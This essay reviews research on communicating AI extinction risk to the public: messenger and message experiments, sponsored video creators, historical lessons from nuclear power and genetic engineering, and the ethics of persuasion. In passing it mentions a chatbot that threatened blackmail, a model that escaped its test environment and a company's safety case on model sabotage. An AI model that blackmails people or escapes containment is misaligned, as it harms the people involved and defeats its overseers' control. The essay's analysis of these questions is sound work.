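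A smaller experiment in China used messengers who differed more from each other. In *Expertise and emotion*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 102 university students mock posts criticizing AI on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The posts appeared under the profiles of popular users, some with expertise in AI and some without, and were worded either calmly or emotionally. Emotional wording raised anxiety about AI regardless of who posted it. Expertise mattered only for the calm posts, which caused less anxiety when they came from an expert.

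The students also rated AI as slightly more useful after critical posts from experts (4.77 out of 7) than after critical posts from non-experts (4.58). Liu and colleagues suggest that distrust of experts made students react against the message. A simpler possibility is that the expert profiles themselves reminded students that AI is useful, since the real users behind them included executives of AI companies and people who regularly recommend AI products. The experiment had no group that saw no posts, so it can't show whether the experts' criticism raised students' opinion of AI or just lowered it less than non-experts' criticism did.

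The test with the widest range of messengers is also Chinese. In April 2026, 635 adults each viewed a mock Weibo post about an AI risk for 40 seconds. The post's stated source was a scientist, a government, an AI company, a traditional news outlet, a popular science commentator or an AI system. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains the data and describes the design, which includes measures of the post's credibility, fear of AI and trust in AI, but it reports no results. With about 106 people per source, the experiment is likely to detect a difference between two sources only if it is about *d* = 0.4 or larger. In the persuasion studies that Kumkale and colleagues combined, the average advantage of credible sources was smaller than that, so the experiment could miss a real difference.

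Other researchers have compared well-known authors or outlets using texts they had published. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Each author made a different argument, and Joy wrote mainly about other technologies, so the study cannot separate the effect of an author's reputation from that of the text's quality. *AI x-risk in the news* has the same problem. It describes before-and-after tests of news items, run by the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity. Concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale after people read an item from *The Economist*. The Observatory suggests that the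 reputation of *The Economist* may have helped, but the item may also have been better written.

### Extinction, jobs and children

There is more evidence about the message itself. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent saw 15 different sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so each message came up about three times per person. The aim was to find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative.

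The jobs theme did best, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Within the top two themes, messages that described a risk did better than appeals to consensus. This offers a little evidence on whether the messenger matters, since an appeal to consensus depends on who agrees with the claim.

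A ranking always puts something last, even if every item on the list is persuasive. Respondents chose the messages they found compelling, but nobody recorded whether they believed the messages or later signed anything. Three messages are few to represent a theme, and one badly worded message can lower its score. This happened to mental health, which would have averaged zero without one very low-scoring message about AI as a therapist. Jobs did well as a theme, but focus group participants rarely saw jobs as a political matter, even though they cared about them. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

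Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and policy organisations that want more public pressure for AI regulation. They think extinction ranked poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to an event with no precedent in their own lives. The ranking did not test any of these explanations. The third fits what Engagious found, because an actual incident gave participants something to relate the danger to. The ranking took place before that incident, so extinction might rank higher now.

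Some critics raise a different objection, that extinction messages distract people from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw none.

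In the first and third experiments, headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. They did not consistently change how people saw immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This gave the critics some support, but it fell just short of significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses. The same headlines also seemed to make immediate harms look more likely, and neither effect appeared in the larger third experiment. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

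People can rate two dangers highly on a questionnaire without giving anything up, but parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, notes that the experiments do not show whether talk of extinction affects political agendas, research funding or regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also rewrote every headline in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing constant, which was sensible for their purpose but means that the results cover only one kind of source.

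### Stories, long readings and a public talk

How a writer presents a danger can matter, as well as which danger they choose. Tabi Ward led an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a harm such as a deepfake, a biased facial recognition system or a chemical weapon designed with AI. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, every story raised concern, and the versions with a single victim raised it more. The difference was statistically significant but small (0.06 on the study's scale).

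Readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, which may explain the extra concern. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent, was the only hypothetical one, so a danger does not have to be real to hold people's attention. In the blog experiment described earlier, mentioning his children's school did not help the climate scientist. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that a personal story may work better when it is about someone harmed by the danger than when it is about the expert.

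Longer material can shift opinions in a single sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 Americans for their views on AI before and after they read excerpts from three published articles on AI catastrophes. After reading, participants agreed less that AI is good for society. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change, was about 147,000 to 1 in favour of a change. Views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly moved, and the result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, even though that question was closest to what participants had read.

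Participants also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the survey asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order. People may have answered the second set more doubtfully regardless of what they read.

The other 718 participants in the experiment read neutral explanations of AI. Half of these explanations used human-like language, such as saying that models "think", and half avoided it. The difference in language had no clear effect on people's views of AI. Hou and colleagues conclude that substance may matter more than style, at least over one session. The experiment did not test whether the messenger matters, though, because no participant learned that a particular person was speaking.

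The longest message researchers have tested was an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

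In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, if AI companies go largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. That overstates the change, because people chose between broad bands and the median moved up by one. The average rose by about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Those who had known little about the subject were the most likely to change their answer.

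| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | –4 |

The pattern resembles the earlier finding that sources most influence people who have not yet formed an opinion. But newcomers here did not start with lower estimates than the others, and the expert row is based on two people who changed their answers.

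The audience was also unusual because it was self-selected. These people chose to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and half of them put the risk at about 50 percent or higher before Soares spoke. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher's answer to a similar question was 5 percent. People willing to hear the argument may also have been readier to accept it, so the same talk might have much less effect on a random group of Americans, or might even annoy them.

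Selection continued during the evening, as forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the published results omit listeners the talk failed to persuade. Those who stayed answered the same questions again after an hour of discussion, which may have prompted some to give the answer the speaker wanted. No comparison group heard a different speaker or talk. Soares also co-wrote the results, though he and Kestin acknowledge most of these weaknesses. The figures therefore can't show how much of the change was due to his arguments, his manner or his position.

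### Paid online creators

Some campaigners believe the messenger matters and are paying new people to deliver their message. Social media and science communicators are among Americans' main sources of information about AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025). In 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described how groups worried about human extinction recruit people who make videos about science, technology or romance novels. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, requires its creators to devote 60 percent of the content they make during the programme to AI's effects on society.

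These creators bring audiences that campaigners don't have. ControlAI, a British non-profit, received just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. An episode of the educational programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. Even if ControlAI's own videos had convinced every viewer, the *SciShow* episode would have matched them by convincing about one viewer in 225.

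Outside a laboratory, the choice of messenger largely determines who hears the warning at all. Experiments miss this effect because researchers make sure that everyone in a group sees the message. The wording affects reach too. At a Frame Fellowship event that The Philadelphia Inquirer attended, Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, said his video about a chatbot that threatened blackmail did badly until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. The video then got 10 million views, though the new title may not have been the only reason.

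View counts don't measure how long people watched or whether they believed what they heard. No published experiment appears to have tested whether sponsored videos about AI risk change viewers' minds. Public awareness has risen, but that could have other causes. The Existential Risk Observatory regularly asks Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counts how many mention AI unprompted. The share has risen from 24 percent in an earlier round (*24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*) to 34 percent. In *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the organisation tentatively attributes the rise to faster progress in AI and the incidents of summer 2026, along with the media attention they received.

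The effect of telling viewers who paid for a video is also unknown. Two related experiments suggest that many viewers would not give a warning less weight on learning this, even though payment is a vested interest. In the Australian sample described earlier, people trusted a critic less when the critic had something to gain, but their belief about the disputed claim did not change. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an American experiment in which more than 1,500 people read policy messages labelled as written by an AI system or a human expert. Most believed the labels, but the messages moved opinions by almost 10 points regardless of the label.

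Neither result transfers directly to YouTube, where viewers may have followed a creator for years and could feel betrayed by a hidden payment. Participants in a psychology experiment have no such relationship with an anonymous critic. Sponsored creators also may not share the sponsor's views. Hank Green, the creator behind *SciShow*, said he takes the various views seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". A viewer who knew this might find the episode more trustworthy because Green is clearly not a campaigner, or less trustworthy because he took money to air a fear he doesn't share.

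### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would have several messengers deliver each of several messages in the same words, and would show each participant one combination chosen at random. The messengers should be ones that campaigners might really choose:

- the head of an AI company
- a former employee who gave up shares to speak out
- a university researcher with no money from the industry
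- a popular online creator
- an unnamed narrator, for comparison

The messages could be a general warning of extinction, an account of a real incident, a forecast of job losses and a description of harm to children. A control group would see no message. The speakers would have to be real people who had approved their messages, since participants might not believe in an invented executive.

The result for any participant can then be broken down as follows:

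outcome = overall average + messenger effect + message effect + pairing effect + individual variation

A messenger's effect is how far the average audience response to that speaker, across all the messages they delivered, lies above or below the overall average. A message's effect is calculated the same way, across all speakers. The messenger matters more than the message if messenger effects vary more than message effects, after allowing for chance. For example, if belief in the danger, on a scale from 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of 2 points between messengers and 6 points between messages, the message would matter more. The experiment on AI and the environment had only two messengers and two messages, so the result depends too heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

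Half of those who watched the creator would be told that a campaign group had paid for the video. Participants would then rate their trust in the speaker, their belief in the claim and their support for a specific policy. The researchers should ask again a month later, because in the 1951 study the trusted sources had lost their advantage by then, and a warning about AI might fade in the same way. To measure reach as well as persuasion, another group could see the videos in an imitation social media feed, where they could scroll past them.

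The sample would have to be large, mainly to test whether a messenger's effect depends on the audience's politics. Detecting a difference of *d* = 0.2 between two messengers takes about 780 people in all. But Engagious found that a messenger works on liberals and not on conservatives. Showing that one messenger's advantage over another is 0.2 larger in one political group than in the other takes about four times as many people, or roughly 3,100, for just two messengers. None of the experiments that varied the messenger had a sample that size.

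The pairing effects might be the most useful result for campaigners. An executive who gives a general warning of extinction may sound like someone advertising a powerful product. If the same executive described how one of the company's own models broke out of a test, that would be admitting a failure, and people tend to believe speakers who say something against their own interest. If so, an executive who is unremarkable on average across all messages could still be the most persuasive person to tell that story.

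## Which lessons from nuclear power and genetic engineering apply to AI?

Until an experiment tracks trust in experts over years instead of minutes, history is the main evidence on how experts win or lose it over that time. But a lesson from nuclear power or GM food applies to AI only if the conditions that made it true then also hold now.

### Published comparisons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw conclusions about governing AI. They cover the early control of a new technology, international security, treaties and domestic safety rules, but public trust is not a main theme. They usually justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm. Critics of the comparison argue that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development whereas states controlled early nuclear research,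 and that no event has created agreement about AI's dangers as Hiroshima did about the bomb's.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without being close. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve America's lead and rejected it, which suggests that rivals would also reject an AI agreement that locked in one country's advantage. This defence is reasonable, but it makes lessons very easy to find, because a nuclear policy counts as a lesson whether or not it would work for AI.

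A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks it is "too easy to learn wrong lessons" from restrictions on GM crops and nuclear power. The commenter argues that neither industry could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers did not see either as uniquely important for competing with other countries. The point about competition fits GM crops better than nuclear technology. The commenter compares AI with railways, while RAND, an American research institute, has compared it with the internet and encryption as well as with nuclear technology and genetic engineering.

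Lessons about trust should apply to AI better than lessons about treaties, because they depend on how people judge a speaker more than on the technology itself. Someone who catches an official in a false reassurance probably reacts in much the same way whether it concerned nuclear power or AI. The relevant differences are who speaks, what they want and how much choice the audience has.

| | Nuclear power | Genetic engineering | AI |
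|---|---|---|---|
| What developers told the public | Mostly reassurance | A warning in 1974, reassurance about food in the 1990s | Warnings and promises, often from the same company |
| How it reached people | Governments and power companies chose the sites | Suppliers mixed it into ordinary food | People choose chatbots, but others decide what to build |
| Benefit people could notice | Electricity like any other | Little from food, more from medicine | Direct and often daily |
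| Best-known accidents | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | No food disaster (BSE was unrelated) | Incidents such as the Hugging Face escape, but no Chernobyl |

### Developers who warn while they build

The biologists who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA in 1974 are the obvious precedent for experts who warn about their own work. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* likens them to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, compared the episode with efforts to prepare for AI and found that both dealt with a danger that nobody had yet seen and that took expertise from several fields to judge. One of the main differences in 2015 was that eminent biologists had led the action on recombinant DNA, while AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk, though that difference has since shrunk.

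A bigger difference is what each group did after warning of the risks. The biologists put off their experiments, and everyone kept to the pause. AI companies have mostly continued building, so the people warning that the technology might kill everyone are also hiring others to build more of it. They may still be sincere. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that an agreement like Asilomar's would be harder to reach today because competition and commercial pressure are stronger. A company that believes its rivals will carry on regardless may see little point in stopping alone, but a pause would be visible to the public in a way that this belief is not.

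Sincere experts can also misjudge their own work. Grace reports that several of the biologists noticed colleagues who agreed that other people's experiments were dangerous but thought their own were safe. Robert Pollack, whose complaint had led Paul Berg to put off the first of these experiments, spoke of a "shade" that comes over scientists' eyes when the problem affects their own research, and said he would probably have done the same. An AI executive could warn honestly about the industry and still underestimate the risks of the company's own models.

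The physicist Leó Szilárd foresaw the atomic bomb more than a decade before anyone built one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises another of Grace's case studies for the institute, credits him with correctly predicting that a nuclear chain reaction could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. He persuaded physicists to withhold many sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to hold back a paper and several countries began weapons programmes. In 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt, who set up a committee on uranium.

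Szilárd was trying to convince officials and colleagues, so his case offers little evidence about lay audiences. It does show that a listener can believe a warning and draw the opposite conclusion from it. Roosevelt saw a bomb that Germany might build as a reason for America to look into building one, although Grace doubts that the committee caused the American project to speed up later. *Go Mobilize?*, Charlie Harrison's 2023 essay on what GM protests can teach AI campaigners, describes the same problem today. A politician who expects AI to become enormously powerful may worry most about China getting it first.

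The lesson that a technology's promoter should not also be its regulator applies to AI, and warnings by developers make it more important. The US Atomic Energy Commission was promoting the reactors it vouched for, so people had reason to doubt its reassurance. When an AI company says that its product is dangerous but that it can manage the danger, people need someone else to check both claims. Several works in Hatz's review recommend a single outside body with a clear mandate and deep technical knowledge. Some also recommend requiring developers to prove that a risk is below a limit set in advance, as nuclear regulators do.

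At present, much of the detailed evidence comes from the AI companies. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The 60-page report took six months, drew on hundreds of people and covered nine pathways to catastrophic harm. Outside inspectors can examine such a report, but lay readers have no way to tell whether it is thorough or just makes the company look good.

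Separating regulation from promotion doesn't by itself create trust, as the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission found during the accident at Three Mile Island. An AI regulator will have the added difficulty that many of the people who know enough to inspect the models have worked for the companies that make them.

### Admitting uncertainty about a distant danger

Nuclear officials usually lost credibility by being too sure that something was safe. The advice to admit uncertainty early applies equally to people who warn about AI, who can be too sure that it is unsafe.

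Admitting uncertainty helped the Asilomar biologists, but they had an easier question. Grace found that the conference dealt almost entirely with experiments scientists could already do, with little sign of preparation for anything 15 years ahead. Evidence therefore arrived within a few years. Predictions about AI systems that do not yet exist can stay unresolved for much longer, so a speaker who admits uncertainty about them gets no early chance to be proved honest. Predictions about intermediate steps, with dates attached, would help to provide earlier evidence.

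No one can copy the biologists' policy of starting with strict rules and adjusting them with experience if the first failure would be final. Grace gives the example of a germ that escapes from a laboratory about once a month. Precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak halve the problem if the germ causes stomach aches, but they only delay the disaster by about a month if it would destroy civilisation. People who warn of extinction are describing the second kind of risk, so a promise to learn from experience can't reassure anyone who believes them.

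### A chosen product and an imposed risk

Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, distinguishes hazard, or how much harm something is likely to do, from "outrage", a mixture of things such as dread, distrust and a lack of choice or control. He thinks outrage largely determines how dangerous people believe something to be. On this account, AI should alarm people less than a reactor or an unlabelled ingredient, because they can choose whether to use a chatbot. People also get something from using AI. *Go Mobilize?* points out that GM food saved shoppers very little money, whereas more than a quarter of the public already used AI every day in 2023.

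Yet Harrison also cites YouGov polling in which people who used AI tools more often were more worried about AI. The most likely reason is that using a chatbot doesn't mean accepting the development of AI, and people get to decide only whether to use the chatbot. Giving up ChatGPT will not stop an employer from using AI to sort job applications, or a company from training a more powerful model. Refusing the product therefore gives no protection from the larger risk, whereas shoppers in 1999 could at least avoid eating GM soya by not buying it.

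So the lesson about giving affected people a say applies to the part of AI that they can't refuse, but it is hard to carry out. The Cambridge council could forbid experiments in Cambridge, and Östhammar could turn away nuclear waste. A town that refuses a data centre protects its own water and electricity supplies, but the company can train the same model elsewhere and sell it to the town.

National bodies would match the problem better. *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that the campaign group Pull the Plug marched through London in early 2026 to demand citizens' assemblies on AI whose decisions would bind the government. The Cambridge board is an encouraging precedent, but its question was much narrower. An assembly asked what to do about "AI" in general would probably be more like the British debate of 2003, in which people who already felt strongly did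 most of the talking. A specific question, such as which tests a model must pass before release, would suit an assembly better.

The lesson of listening before deciding also applies to AI, because people affected by a technology can know things that experts don't. A 2017 report for the UK government advises officials to find out how both the public and experts understand a risk before writing anything. The Cumbrian farmers knew how hill sheep behave. With AI, teachers know how pupils use chatbots for homework, and office workers know which automated decisions nobody checks. Few of them can tell whether a training method will keep a future system under control, so listening to them would improve decisions about use much more than decisions about design.

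### Raising concern instead of lowering it

Most advice on risk communication comes from people who were trying to calm others down. Sandman treats this as one of several tasks. When a danger is small and people are upset, the message is "Calm down". When the danger is serious and people are indifferent, the message is "Watch out!", and he calls this kind of communication precaution advocacy. Many people who speak about AI risk think they are in the second situation.

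In polls, most Americans say they are concerned about a threat to human survival, yet few rank AI among their most important issues. Some may express concern only to be polite to pollsters. Others may find the subject too frightening or hopeless to think about, a reaction that Sandman (2009) describes among people who deny climate change. These people are already upset, so stronger warnings may make them avoid the subject even more. Campaigners need to know which group they are addressing, which is another reason to listen first.

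In *Go Mobilize?*, Harrison draws lessons for AI campaigners from the opposition to GM food. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 33 to 51 percent in Britain and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece. Harrison attributes much of the increase to "trigger events", including BSE and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, combined with protest and hostile press coverage. He recommends that AI campaigners talk less about probabilities and more about injustice, for instance that a few executives are deciding humanity's future without asking anyone. He also recommends naming a villain, as GM protesters did when they called Monsanto "Monsatan".

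The figures don't show that this kind of message caused the rise, since the triggers, the protests and the press coverage all happened at the same time. Harrison acknowledges that his research was limited. He spent 70 to 80 hours on GM crops and about 10 on applying the lessons to AI. He also sees a risk that the GM protesters didn't face. AI campaigners have sympathisers inside the laboratories who may resent being called villains, whereas the GM protesters had none inside Monsanto. In a later comment, he suggested that the atomic scientists who campaigned after the war may be a closer match than the GM protesters, because many AI researchers are protesting too.

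A more serious problem with copying the campaign against GM food is that it won in Europe even though most scientists think its central claim about food safety was wrong. Its history can therefore help explain what persuades people, but it is a poor guide to deserving their trust.

The warning against advertising one's own trustworthiness applies to people who raise alarm as much as to those who reassure. Critics saw Monsanto's modest advertisements as a trick, and a speaker who insists on being sincere about the risk of extinction invites the same suspicion. In *A Point of View*, a BBC essay, the philosopher Onora O'Neill observes that a shop shows confidence in its goods better by taking back unwanted ones without questions than by making any claim about them. People who resign and lose their shares also show their conviction through their actions, as does a company that promises to accept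 an outside inspector's verdict, if it cannot later withdraw the promise.

### Fischhoff's stages

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had watched industry after industry make the same mistakes. In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995), he arranged them as stages, each with a strategy that its users hope will be enough. The first is "All we have to do is get the numbers right." Later stages add to the earlier ones, so an organisation that involves the public still needs correct numbers. Fischhoff called the account speculative, and it describes experience more than it tests a theory. The right-hand column applies the stages to AI.

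| Stage | Why it is not enough | Nearest example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get the numbers right | Silence looks suspicious once people start to worry | Unpublished safety tests |
| Tell people the numbers | Raw figures make experts seem out of touch | Survey estimates of the chance of extinction |
| Explain the numbers | People receive far more than they can use | Long technical risk reports |
| Show that people have accepted similar risks | The choice of comparison looks self-serving | Used in reverse, by likening AI to nuclear war |
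| Show that it is a good deal | A different wording can reverse people's preference | Promises of scientific and medical progress |
| Treat people nicely | Charm looks like a substitute for substance | Popular video creators |
| Make people partners | Experts have to share decisions and may reveal new problems | Proposed citizens' assemblies |

Most communication about AI risk is at the second or third stage. When a researcher tells the public that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the public can't tell where the number came from or what to do with it. Fischhoff advised choosing the few facts that would change a decision. He cited Jon Merz's work on a neck-artery operation, in which only a few of the many possible side effects made any practical difference to whether a patient should have it. The difference between a 10 and a 20 percent chance of extinction probably matters less to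 a voter than whether anyone outside the company has tested the model and who could stop its release if it failed the tests.

Other people want an explanation of how the dangerous process works, not numbers. Fischhoff and his colleagues therefore compared lay people's understanding of a hazard with the experts' and wrote messages to fill the gaps. The executives' names didn't persuade focus groups, but the story of a model escaping from its test environment did, perhaps because it showed them how AI could become dangerous.

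Risk comparisons, the fourth stage, were once used to make people accept nuclear power and are now used to make people take the risks of AI seriously. A nuclear official used to say that a reactor was no more dangerous than a meteor, whereas in 2023 many AI researchers and executives signed a statement that put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Fischhoff's objection applies to both uses. Most comparisons prove little, because people accept or refuse a risk partly for what they get in return, and listeners notice when someone has picked a comparison to suit an argument. He quotes a manual for chemical plant managers that printed a table of comparisons with a warning, in capital letters, that using them could severely damage the manager's credibility.

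Very little communication about AI has reached the last stage, partnership with the public. Companies and campaigners both consult the public, but mainly to learn which messages work. People in a focus group may choose between slogans, but they have no influence over what the slogans are for. Fischhoff hoped partnership would lead to "fewer, but better conflicts". He didn't expect it to end disputes, and thought it shouldn't, because some people really are getting a bad deal.

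### Persuading and informing

Each of these lessons can help people gain trust, including those who don't deserve it. In *How to trust intelligently*, O'Neill (2013) calls the aim of more trust "stupid". Sensible people want to trust those who are reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand, and to mistrust the rest. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she recalls the investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and, if anything, trusted too much.

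If O'Neill is right, communicators should not start by asking how to get people to trust them. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture, she explains that speakers can't obtain trust directly, because other people give or withhold it. They can only be trustworthy and provide evidence of it. Publishing information isn't enough, since many people will not find it or be able to judge it. The evidence is also never complete, and in a lecture at the University of Cambridge she noted that people who have proof don't need to trust.

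Some campaigners would answer that there isn't time for this. MIRI argues in *The Problem* that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt the development of more powerful AI. If that is true, patiently helping people to weigh the evidence might take too long, while a campaign that moves them quickly could save everyone. Harrison adds that intellectual arguments about future risks do not mobilise the public. Scientists received similar advice in 2007, when a communication scholar and the journalist Chris Mooney urged them in a *Science* commentary to "frame" climate change in terms that mattered to each audience. The scholar later acknowledged in *Sciences, Publics, Politics* (Issues in Science and Technology) that nobody had yet tested the idea.

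Persuasion and honesty are compatible much of the time. A vivid account of a real incident is both persuasive and evidence, but it misleads if the speaker leaves out that the model was in a test, or what stopped it. Accusing executives of gambling with other people's lives is fair if it describes what they know and do. But the cloning of Dolly the sheep gave Europeans no information about whether soya was safe to eat, and a campaigner who waited for a similarly unrelated scare to use against AI would be raising concern without giving anyone a reason for it. Paying a popular creator and hiding the payment is worse, because it conceals a fact that viewers could use to judge the message.

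One rough test of a campaign is whether it would still work if its audience read the plan. The nuclear industry's campaign in Nevada failed this test when its plan leaked.

Urgency is also a weaker excuse for deceiving the public than it first appears. Deception works best when people have to act only once, before they can discover it. A halt to AI development would have to last for years, during which people would see no catastrophe, either because the halt was working or because there had never been a danger. Public support would have to continue throughout, even as journalists and companies exposed exaggerations. An executive who sincerely believes that China will win the race could also use urgency to justify falsely reassuring the public about safety.

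What urgency does justify is speaking before the evidence is complete, and speaking plainly, as the biologists did in 1974.
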